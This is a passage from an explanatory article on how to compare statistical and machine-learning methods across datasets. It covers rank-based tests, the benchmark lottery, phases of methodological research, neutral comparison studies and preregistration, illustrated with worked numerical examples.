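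The same reasoning applies across papers. Lange and colleagues note that most papers share some of their datasets with others. If two papers use ten datasets each and share six, they cover 14 datasets between them, and any agreement between their results comes partly from using the same data.

### Three summaries, three winners

Once the scores are in, the author has to combine them. Here are invented accuracies for three methods on six datasets.

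| Dataset | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 90% | 91% |
| 2 | 84% | 85% | 86% |
| 3 | 77% | 78% | 79% |
| 4 | 82% | 83% | 80% |
| 5 | 80% | 74% | 71% |
| 6 | 75% | 69% | 66% |
| Average accuracy | **81.2%** | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| Average rank | 2.17 | **1.83** | 2.00 |
| Outright wins | 2 | 1 | **3** |

Each method is best by a different measure. A has the highest average because it is far ahead on datasets 5 and 6. B is rarely first but never last, which gives it the best average rank. C wins on the most datasets, by one point each time, but is worst on the other three.

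These summaries reward different things, though none is wrong. Demšar dislikes averaging accuracy because he doubts that a point of accuracy means the same on an easy dataset as on a hard one, and because one very large success or failure can outweigh everything else. He accepts averages for closely related problems, such as records of one disease from several hospitals. An average rank doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between methods, but it does depend on which other methods are in the table. Without A, methods B and C each win three datasets, and B's lead over C disappears.

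Performance profiles keep more of the information. For every distance from the best score, a profile gives the share of datasets on which a method comes at least that close. Profiles come from research on optimisation software, and Arnold and Loeppky (2015), in *The Problem with Assessing Statistical Methods*, recommend them to statisticians.

| Distance from the best score | Method A | Method B | Method C |
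|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points (wins) | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | **3 of 6** |
| At most 1 point | 3 of 6 | **4 of 6** | 3 of 6 |
| At most 2 points | **6 of 6** | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

A suits someone who can accept a loss of two points, because it is never more than two points behind. Arnold and Loeppky likewise pay most attention to the end of the curve where methods do badly, because differences among very small errors hardly matter. They compared seven ways of choosing the settings at which to run a slow computer model. One method was best almost a quarter of the time, but its curve was about level with those of four others.

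However, profiles can make weak evidence look strong. One such plot shows smooth curves based on 50 repetitions on each of 24 test problems, but those 24 are four basic problems, each in two versions and three sizes. The curves have no margin of error, and the effective number of problems could be much closer to four than to 24.

### Tests across datasets

Demšar read 174 papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning between 1999 and 2003 and found that authors who tested for differences between methods relied almost entirely on pairwise t-tests. A t-test across datasets needs about 30 datasets unless the differences in performance between the two methods are normally distributed, and with fewer datasets there is too little data to check whether they are.

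Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test for comparing two methods. The test ranks the differences between their scores by size, regardless of which method won, and then adds up the ranks of each method's wins. For A and B above, the four one-point differences share ranks 1 to 4 and get 2.5 each, and the two six-point differences share ranks 5 and 6 and get 5.5 each. B's wins add up to 10 and A's to 11, so the test finds almost no difference between them. Demšar also compared a decision tree with a version that had one setting tuned, on 14 datasets. The sums were 93 for the tuned version and 12 for the original. Significance at the 5% level required the smaller sum to be 21 or less, so the tuned version was significantly better.

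The sign test needs only the number of wins, but it is weaker than the Wilcoxon test. If two methods are equally good, the chance that one of them wins on all five datasets is 2 × (½)⁵, or 6.25%. With only five datasets, therefore, a two-sided sign test can never reach the 5% level, and neither can a two-sided Wilcoxon test. Demšar's table counts five wins out of five as significant, apparently because it uses a normal approximation.

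For more than two methods he recommends the Friedman test, which the economist Milton Friedman devised in 1937. It checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. If they do, a follow-up test looks for the pairs that differ. Two methods in a comparison of k methods on N datasets are significantly different if their average ranks are further apart than

$$CD=q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}},$$

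where q comes from a table and grows with the number of methods. When an author compares ten methods on 14 datasets, two of them must be 3.6 places apart. With 50 datasets, 1.9 places are enough.

In Demšar's example with four versions of a decision tree, the conclusion depends on the follow-up test. The average ranks were 3.14 for the untuned tree, 2.89 and 2.00 for the trees with one tuned setting, and 1.96 for the tree with both. The Friedman test found a difference among the four, but the largest gap was 1.18 and the critical difference for comparing all pairs was 1.25, so no pair differed significantly. An author who had planned only to compare each tuned tree with the untuned one would have had a critical difference of 1.16 and found one improvement. Holm's procedure, which relaxes the threshold after each success, found two. An author could honestly report any of these results, so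 she should choose the test before she sees the ranks. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) describes stronger procedures for comparing all pairs.

Many authors instead test each dataset separately and count the significant wins. Demšar gives an example in which one method beats another on all 1,000 datasets, but never significantly. The count would be zero, although chance would be a very unlikely explanation for so many wins. The count can also be too high. If two equally good methods are compared on 20 datasets, there is a 64% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level.

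*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) gives a way to count the datasets on which a method is better, with a guaranteed limit on the chance of overcounting. In its simplest form, a researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and checks whether the smallest is at most 0.05 divided by the number of datasets, the next at most 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. Suppose five datasets give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.30. Four of these are below 0.05, but the procedure counts only three, because 0.04 is above 0.05/2. This supports the claim that the method is better on at least three of these five datasets, but not any claim about other datasets.

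### When two methods are as good as equal

A test that finds no difference doesn't show that two methods are equal, as *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (2016) stresses. The study may have been too small to detect a difference. A test on thousands of datasets, however, would find even a difference of a hundredth of a point, which is too small to matter.

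*Time for a change* (2016) replaces the test with three probabilities. The analyst sets a zone of practical equality, such as any average difference in accuracy of less than one point. She then uses Bayesian statistics to calculate, from the data, the probabilities that the true average gain lies below, inside and above that zone. In the simplest version, the probabilities for the size of the gain follow the same bell-like curve as a t-test. The table applies this method to three invented studies.

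| Datasets | Average gain | Spread | New method worse | Practically equal | New method better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 points | 5 points | 13% | 21% | 66% |
| 50 | 2.0 points | 5 points | under 0.1% | 8% | 92% |
| 50 | 0.2 points | 2 points | under 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.3% |

A significance test would not find a significant difference in either the first or the third study. The probabilities distinguish a study that is too small to settle whether the two methods differ from one that shows they are interchangeable.

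*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) also sets the limits of the zone at one point, but acknowledges that no choice is uniquely correct. One point is generous for a machine that already reads postal codes with very few mistakes. An author who sets the zone after seeing her results can widen it until her fast but slightly less accurate method counts as equal.

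### The benchmark lottery

Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues named this kind of instability in a 2021 paper, *The Benchmark Lottery*. They looked at established benchmarks in several fields, including language, vision and recommender systems, and found that choosing different tasks could considerably change the methods' rankings. A method's reputation may therefore depend on which tasks its field happened to adopt.

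The formula for the standard error shows when the result of a comparison is largely due to chance. The table gives the chance that the worse of two methods has the better average, if the datasets are drawn at random and the gains vary by 5 points between datasets.

| Datasets | True gain of 2 points | True gain of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 41% |
| 20 | 4% | 33% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 24% |

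Twenty datasets are fairly safe for identifying the better of two methods when they differ by 2 points. But methods at the top of a leaderboard are often half a point apart, and at that gap even a comparison on 50 datasets picks the wrong method almost a quarter of the time. This explains why later results seem to conflict. Gusev and Zaytsev found that small random subsets of datasets reproduced whole rankings quite well, while in the survival benchmark with 288 rankings, eight of the 13 methods could come first. Whole rankings are easier to reproduce because they include some clearly bad methods, which stay at the bottom whichever datasets are used, while the methods competing for first place are usually nearly equal.

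An author can measure how much the winner depends on the choice of datasets without rerunning any method. She draws datasets at random from her list, allowing repeats, until she has as many as the list contains. She then works out the winner, and repeats the process many times. If some datasets are related, she should draw whole groups of related datasets. For the six datasets in the table of invented scores, A has the highest average in 85% of draws. B has the best average rank in only 34%, so its first place by that measure is mostly luck.

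### One winner, or a map

Many statisticians object to naming an overall winner. Bartoš and colleagues say the search for one is often unrealistic and unhelpful, and cite a 2024 paper in which Carolin Strobl and Friedrich Leisch argue against the idea that one method fits all datasets. Doove, Wilderjans and colleagues (2017) call the question of the best method meaningless when the winner varies between types of data.

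Strobl and Leisch had earlier worked with Eugster on an alternative, described in *(Psycho-)Analysis of Benchmark Experiments*. Like Smith-Miles, they start from the characteristics of each dataset, but they borrow a technique that psychologists use to study people's preferences. It splits the datasets into groups wherever the ranking of the methods changes, giving a separate ranking for each kind of data.

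Arnold and Loeppky disagree. They accept that no method is best on every problem, but think some are more likely than others to do well on a new one. They complain that authors who analyse each test case separately leave readers with pages of plots and no advice. Somebody also has to choose a software package's default method, which most users will never change.

Mapping where a method works better takes many datasets. If an author suspects that her method gains 2 points more on small tables than on large ones, she needs about 200 datasets to test this, compared with 50 to detect an average gain of 2 points. She needs four times as many because the difference between two halves of a collection has twice the standard error of the overall average. If she splits 50 datasets into five groups, a 2-point gain has only a 24% chance of being detected in each group, and some groups will show large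 differences by luck. Boulesteix and Hable's team recommend defining the groups before the analysis and reporting all of them, as medical researchers do with subgroups of patients. They also suggest modelling the gain as a function of a dataset's characteristics, which uses all the datasets at once.

Reporting only the average gain hides how much the true gains vary across datasets, which τ measures. If the true gains are normally distributed with a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 4, the method that is better on average is worse on about 31% of datasets. An author can report τ next to the average even with too few datasets to explain the variation.

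A hospital can use both numbers. Suppose it tests the two methods on about 100 of its own patients, and the new one does 1 point worse, with a standard error of 3 points. Evidence from similar datasets suggests a gain of 2 points, give or take 4. Weighting each figure by one over its variance gives

$$\frac{2/4^2-1/3^2}{1/4^2+1/3^2}\approx 0.1 \text{ points},$$

so the hospital has no reason to switch. With 1,000 test patients, the standard error would be about 1 point, and the hospital's own result would count for 94% of the answer.

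## Combining the evidence in stages, with tests by independent researchers

The hospital can combine its own results with evidence from similar datasets only if it trusts that evidence, much of which comes from the people who invented the method. Medicine had the same problem with new drugs and addressed it with a series of studies. Each study lets the developers claim a little more than the last, and outsiders check the claims along the way. Several statisticians want to test methods the same way.

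### Datasets as patients

In the analogy with medicine, a method stands for a treatment and a dataset for a patient. A simulation stands for a laboratory study, because the researcher controls the conditions and knows the truth, but the conditions may differ from those in practice. Boulesteix and colleagues argue that nobody would accept medical journals that published small early trials of new drugs but no large later ones, yet journals on data analysis often treat the equivalent of the large trials as not worth publishing.

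Doctors running a trial decide beforehand which patients to admit, account for everyone who drops out, and analyse patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they stopped taking the drug. In the same way, when a method crashes on a dataset, a researcher can keep that dataset in the comparison and give the method the score a simple reference method gets there. The reference method can also act as a placebo. If 5% of patients have a side effect, a rule that always predicts "no side effect" is wrong only 5% of the time, so a complicated method with a 5% error rate is no more accurate than that rule.

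Blinding helps here, as it does in simulations. If the researchers call the methods A, B and C until the study ends, the inventor of one method can't search its code for mistakes more or less carefully than she searches the code of its rivals.

The analogy with clinical trials is imperfect in several ways. A doctor can usually give a patient only one of the treatments under comparison, while a researcher can run every method on every dataset. This makes comparisons more precise, but it also lets an author try dozens of versions of a method and report the best one. Researchers can recruit patients at hospitals, but they have no register of datasets from which to draw a sample. A patient is also a clear unit, whereas researchers have made at least 14 datasets from the yeast data. Finally, doctors can see whether a patient recovers, but most real datasets do not contain the true answer when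 the task is to estimate an effect.

Like surgery, methods also depend on their users more than pills do. In one experiment, 29 teams of analysts received the same data and were asked whether football players with darker skin get more red cards, and some of their answers contradicted each other. If an expert in method A runs both A and B, the comparison is like one between operations performed by senior surgeons and by trainees. If two experts each run only their own method, nobody can tell whether a better result comes from the method or the analyst. Each expert would have to run the other's method as well, which would be unethical in surgery but is harmless when analysing a dataset.

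### The four phases of research on a method

*Phases of methodological research in biostatistics* (Heinze, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2023) divides research on a method into four phases, like those of drug development.

| Phase | Typical work | What people know afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| I | Introduce the idea, prove its properties, try it on a very simple example | Whether the method is valid in theory |
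| II | Simulate a limited range of settings, compare a few methods, analyse simple real examples | Whether analysts can use it with caution in some settings or should avoid it |
| III | Compare it with its competitors in a wide range of settings, ideally in a neutral study | Where it is safe to use, and where it beats its competitors |
| IV | Review all the evidence, look for conditions in which it breaks down, study how people use it | When to prefer it, when not to, and which checks to run |

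The usual statistics paper, with its theorem, simulation and single example, stops at phase II. A phase III study should also test which of a method's assumptions matter. Textbooks list normally distributed errors as an assumption of linear regression, for instance, but in large samples its estimates remain consistent without it. The software should improve from phase to phase, from code that early adopters can run to a fast and reliable program that anyone can use.

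The main example is Firth's correction for logistic regression. Suppose that ten patients take a drug and all ten have their blood pressure under control, compared with five of ten patients who don't take it. The odds of control with the drug are 10 to 0, so the estimated odds ratio is infinite, and the software prints an absurdly large number or an error message. In a simple table like this one, Firth's correction amounts to adding half a patient to each of the four groups. The odds ratio becomes

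$$\frac{10.5/0.5}{5.5/5.5}=21,$$

which is still large but finite.

David Firth derived the correction in 1993 (phase I). In 2002 Heinze and a colleague published the first simulation showing that it improved on earlier solutions to the problem (phase II). In 2016 another team tested it in 465 simulated scenarios and confirmed that it makes the estimates less biased and more precise (phase III). A second group found that two modified versions gave better predicted probabilities. A 2018 article summarised the evidence and advised analysts on detecting and handling the problem (phase IV).

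The whole process took 25 years. It was not fully independent, because Heinze worked on the phase II study, one of the phase III studies and the phase IV article. But the study with 465 scenarios was meant to be neutral, and nobody on its team had published on the correction.

Few methods get this far. In a pilot study, Heinze and colleagues classified the articles in one volume of each of four biostatistics journals. Most *Biometrika* articles were phase I, phase II was the most common in the other three journals, and only a few articles were phase IV. One person rated each journal, so differences between the journals may partly reflect differences between the raters. Heinze and colleagues present the phases as a basis for discussion and don't want a regulator to enforce them.

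### Neutral comparison studies

Phase III depends on people who don't mind which method wins. Boulesteix and colleagues set three conditions for a neutral comparison study:

1. The article is mainly about the comparison and does not introduce a new method.
2. The authors are reasonably neutral. Someone who published one of the methods six months ago is less neutral than someone who has often used several of them to help clients.
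3. The authors choose the methods, datasets and performance measures in a rational way.

The third condition takes the most work. There may be hundreds of methods for a task, so the authors need a rule for narrowing them down, such as including only methods that at least three applied studies have used. They should then pick more or less at random from those that qualify, and set each one up as people normally would. They should also sample the datasets from a collection that represents the field.

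Authors can have opinions and still meet the second condition. For example, one team that compared two ways of fitting curves, splines and fractional polynomials, included experts in both. Bartoš and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers who disagree build a shared simulation benchmark together, so that none of them can bias it. Alternatively, some groups could supply the data-generating processes and others the methods.

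Readers who can't find a neutral study can look only at how the older methods compare with each other in papers that introduce new methods, as Buchka and colleagues did. However, the inventors may have run all the older methods carelessly.

Researchers who run neutral studies also make arbitrary choices, often include too few datasets, and usually apply each method in a standard way without knowing much about the subject. A method that needs an expert's judgement may therefore look worse than it would in practice. Two neutral studies of the same question can disagree, which is one reason to do several and pool their results, as medical researchers do with trials in a meta-analysis.

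### Exploratory and confirmatory studies

A neutral team can still search through its results and report whatever stands out. Lange and colleagues therefore add a distinction, already used in other sciences, between exploratory and confirmatory research. In exploratory research, people look for patterns and change direction as they learn, accepting some false alarms so that they don't miss a good idea. In confirmatory research, they test a hypothesis they wrote down beforehand, using a study designed to test it, and try above all not to recommend something that doesn't work.

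Lange and colleagues argue that an inventor's evaluation of her own method is almost always exploratory, partly because she prefers that method and may already have seen the test data. Nobody has any evidence on how the method behaves before she runs it, so she also can't form a precise hypothesis or work out how many datasets she needs.

Running the same study again with new random numbers doesn't make it confirmatory. A confirmatory hypothesis has to be about an existing method, and researchers have to state exactly where it should hold. For example, it might be that a regression method needs more than a certain number of patients to produce an answer, or that one method is on average ten times faster than another on a named collection of datasets. A claim that a method "performs better" becomes a hypothesis only once the researchers have fixed the measure and the size of the difference.

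Lange and colleagues surveyed 115 articles and found none that described any part of its research as exploratory or confirmatory, and only one that stated its hypotheses explicitly. Many authors wrote that their results were "as expected", so they probably had predictions that they did not state in advance. Lange and colleagues suspect that researchers often present exploratory findings as confirmatory.

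They recommend a written protocol for studies of methods, and for confirmatory ones also preregistration, which means filing the protocol in a public archive with a time stamp before the study begins. Besides the items that Pawel and colleagues want in a simulation protocol, it should contain:

- the hypotheses and the result that would count for or against each one
- the rules for including datasets and the reason for their number
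- what the researchers already know about the datasets, including published results on them
- how neutral they are towards each method, and what they have already run

The last two items matter most for well-worn datasets. A time-stamped plan to analyse the Pima diabetes data proves little, because anyone can look up how most methods perform on them. A confirmatory study needs different data from those that suggested the hypothesis, ideally data that nobody on the team has analysed.

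In practice, most studies fall somewhere between the two extremes. Lange and colleagues give the example of a benchmark of 13 survival methods, which some of them had worked on and which later gave 288 different rankings. The benchmark's team fixed the datasets and methods in advance and tried to be neutral, but still had to make some decisions along the way. Lange and colleagues regard the result as rough confirmation. An independent team later reproduced some of the findings in a slightly different set-up, which is better evidence than any label on the original study.

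### Designing simulations and real-data tests together

A confirmatory study can use simulated data, real data or both. Friedrich and Friede want researchers to plan the two together, so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. Their three ways of combining evidence come from social scientists who use both interviews and numerical data.

*Embedding* relies mainly on one kind of evidence and adds a little of the other. The usual statistics paper does this by combining a large simulation with one real example.

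*Merging* gives both a full role, as in the comparison that used 40 published meta-analyses and a simulation.

*Connecting* means using the results of one study to design another. A researcher can base her simulation on the features of a real dataset, or reconstruct patients' survival times from a published graph and generate similar data. Using semi-synthetic data is also a form of connecting.

A researcher could also use simulations to find the settings that matter most for a method, then look for real datasets with those features. This would give a good reason for choosing each dataset and point the researcher towards data on which the method might fail. In 2022, Friedrich and Friede knew of nobody who had done this. They also advise choosing real datasets that range from favourable to difficult, as a careful researcher would when choosing data-generating processes.

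Suitable real data can be hard to get. Friedrich and Friede describe a study that compared ways of estimating the risk of side effects in 17 randomised trials. The companies that owned the data ran the analyses and sent only summary results, which protected the patients' privacy. More than two-thirds were cancer trials, so the results may not hold for other diseases.

### One method from idea to accepted tool

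Suppose the statistician now wants to estimate how much a drug lowers blood pressure from ordinary hospital records, in which doctors decided who took it. Those who took the drug are 65 years old on average, and the others are 55. Blood pressure rises by half a unit per year of age, so without the drug the older group's pressure would be 5 units higher. If the drug lowers pressure by 8 units, simply comparing the two groups' averages would suggest a reduction of only 3.

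Her idea is to give each untreated patient a weight, so that older patients count for more, and to adjust the weights until the average age, body weight and starting pressure match those of the treated group. She then compares the two groups' average pressures six months later. (Statisticians already use methods like this, but suppose that she is the first to think of it.)

If pressure without the drug follows a straight line in age, a group's average pressure without the drug depends only on its average age. Any difference in average pressure between two groups with the same average age must then be due to the drug. The same reasoning applies to the other characteristics. She proves that her estimate approaches the drug's true average effect on the treated patients as the number of patients grows. The proof requires that the records contain everything that influences both who gets the drug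 and later pressure, that the relationships are straight lines, and that the untreated group includes people comparable to the treated ones.

**The stress simulation.** She then breaks the second condition on purpose by adding a curved term, 0.02 × (age − 65)², to everyone's pressure. The ages have a standard deviation of 5 years in the treated group and 10 in the untreated group, and in this example the weighting shifts the average age but not the spread. The average of (age − 65)² is therefore 25 in the treated group and 100 in the weighted untreated group, which gives a bias of

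$$0.02\times(100-25)=1.5 \text{ units}.$$

The method estimates a fall of 9.5 instead of the true 8. If the estimate has a standard error of 0.75, only about 48% of the 95% confidence intervals contain the true value. With four times as many patients, the standard error halves but the bias stays, and coverage drops to about 2%. She changes the method so that it also matches the average of the squared ages, and runs everything again. The new version works unless there are fewer than 300 untreated patients, in which case a few elderly people get most of the weight.

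Simulations cannot show whether the hospital's records meet the first condition, that nothing important is missing, so she checks her method against effects that are already known. Earlier trials showed that the drug does not change cholesterol, so she uses cholesterol as a negative control. Before weighting, the treated group's cholesterol is 9 units higher. After weighting, the difference is 1 unit, with a standard error of 2. As a positive control, she uses an older drug that lowered blood pressure by 10 units in trials. Her method estimates a reduction of 9.1 units, with a standard error of 0.9.

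**Varied datasets.** She writes down rules for choosing hospitals, excluding any she used while developing the method. At each hospital she estimates the effect of an older drug and measures how far the estimate is from the trial result. Hospital patients differ from trial patients, so even a perfect method's estimates would not match the trials exactly. She compares her method with a regression that adjusts for the same characteristics. She expects a gain of about half a unit, with a spread of 1.2 units between hospitals. She therefore needs nearly 50 hospitals by the formula for the number of datasets, and she finds 48. Her method is closer to the trials by 0.5 units on average, with a 95% interval from about 0.15 to 0.85. Regression is closer at 16 of the 48 hospitals.

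A team that has used both methods for clients, and invented neither, runs the outside comparison. It registers the hypothesis that her method is closer on average when there are at least 300 untreated patients. It then finds 100 other hospitals, asks an expert in each method to check the settings, and runs the analysis. Her method is closer by an average of 0.3 units, with a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.54, but regression is closer at 40 of the hospitals. Some of the original gain was over-optimism or luck.

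After the method has been in use for years, somebody reviews the studies that used it. In several of them, analysts had also matched the groups on blood pressure readings taken after patients started the drug, which hides part of its effect. The software now warns against this. It also reports how many unweighted patients the weighted group is equivalent to, so users can see when the estimate rests on too few people.

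The table gives the most that she, or anyone else, could claim after each stage.

| Stage | Phase | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | I | The method is valid in large samples if the three conditions hold. |
| Stress simulation | II | Its intervals are reliable in the simulated settings with at least 300 untreated patients. It fails if it doesn't match the squares and the relationship is curved. |
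| Controls | II | At one hospital, the method removed the differences between the groups that these controls could detect. |
| Varied datasets | II to III | At 48 hospitals chosen by stated rules, it was closer to the trials than regression by about half a unit on average, according to its inventor. |
| Outside comparison | III | With at least 300 untreated patients, it is slightly better than regression on average, but not at every hospital. |
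| Years of use | IV | Analysts know when to prefer it, which mistakes to avoid and which checks to run. |

A hospital that already uses regression might reasonably ignore a gain of 0.3 units. Neither the theorem nor the inventor's own comparison could have shown this.

### Objections

The most practical objection is that late-phase research does little for a researcher's career. Heinze and colleagues complain that funders mostly pay for early work while expecting results that only phase IV could provide, that many journals favour new methods, and that young researchers need "original" work to get a permanent job. They point out that this standard would rule out some of medicine's most useful trials, such as RECOVERY, which tested existing drugs on COVID-19 patients. Boulesteix and colleagues answer that good comparison studies attract many readers and citations, so journals need not fear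 that publishing them will hurt their reputation. They give no figures, and even if they are right, this doesn't help a young researcher whose employer counts new methods.

Nobody in this debate wants to ban papers that present a method with a theorem and a small simulation. Bartoš and colleagues accept such studies as an early phase of research, and Lange and colleagues value exploratory research as highly as confirmatory research. If every inventor had to find 48 hospitals before publishing, many would give up, and some good methods would never appear. The phases avoid this problem because they limit only what an author may claim.

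In one way the bar would be lower than it is now. Buchka and colleagues ask editors and reviewers to accept new methods that don't perform best everywhere, because expecting them to do so encourages authors to produce such results. But not every failed idea deserves its own paper. Boulesteix and colleagues admit that most of their own ideas disappoint, and suggest reporting failures inside large comparison studies.

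In his blog post *Statisticians don’t use statistical evidence to decide what statistical methods to use*, Gelman doubts that medicine is the right model for statistics. Boulesteix and three co-authors had written to him that medicine relied on anecdotes for most of its history, as statistics still does, and that statisticians could learn from how it changed. They proposed a pyramid of evidence with systematic reviews and preregistered neutral comparisons at the top. Gelman replied that he was less optimistic than they were about evidence-based medicine, and that it is not easy to choose teaching methods from research either. A reader asked what evidence there was that medicine had benefited from the change.

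Much of the proposal holds up against Gelman's short reply. Writing down plans, having different people invent and test a method, and accounting for every dropped dataset would make sense even if evidence-based medicine had disappointed. His doubt applies more strongly to the pyramid, because ranking evidence can lead people to trust a neutral study of 100 irrelevant datasets over an expert who knows the problem.

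Strobl and Leisch object to the goal of confirmatory research because it is very hard to say which population of datasets a study should generalise to. Lange and colleagues call this an important question but don't settle it. They answer a related objection, that statistics and machine learning lack the strong theories needed to derive hypotheses. Doctors often have no strong theory of why a drug works either, but they can still run a confirmatory trial because they know from earlier phases what to expect. Lange and colleagues concede that research on methods has not yet reached that point.

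### What journals and conferences do now

Lange and colleagues reported in November 2025 that most leading statistics journals encourage authors to share data and code but don't require it. Very few, including the *Biometrical Journal* and the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, check that the code reproduces the results. Encouragement has not been enough so far. In the October 2026 version of their proposal, Bartoš and colleagues cite several reviews finding that researchers who run simulation studies often don't share their code and rarely report the Monte Carlo error of their results.

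The *Biometrical Journal* published a special collection on neutral comparison studies in 2024. Researchers have also begun to use the phases in other work. *Equality, equity, diversity, and inclusion principles*, a 2025 paper about applying such principles to research on statistical methods, uses the phases to explain which kind of research each recommendation concerns.

Machine-learning conferences have done more to reward datasets than to reward confirmation, although NeurIPS tried out preregistration in 2020.

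Lange and colleagues want journals to go further and require authors to state how neutral they are towards each method, much as they now declare financial interests, and to say which parts of their work are exploratory. Papers on new methods would include a section on how the inventors arrived at the final version, including the attempts that failed. Readers usually can't see how inventors tuned a method, so they might learn more from this section than from another table of results.

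The journal *Cortex* introduced registered reports in 2013, and journals in several other sciences have adopted them. Reviewers judge the plan before the study begins, and the journal then promises to publish the results whatever they are, so the format would deal with the pressure to win. It would suit neutral comparisons, because their authors can describe the methods and datasets completely in advance. As with simulation protocols, the weakness is that a researcher can run the whole comparison before she submits the plan.
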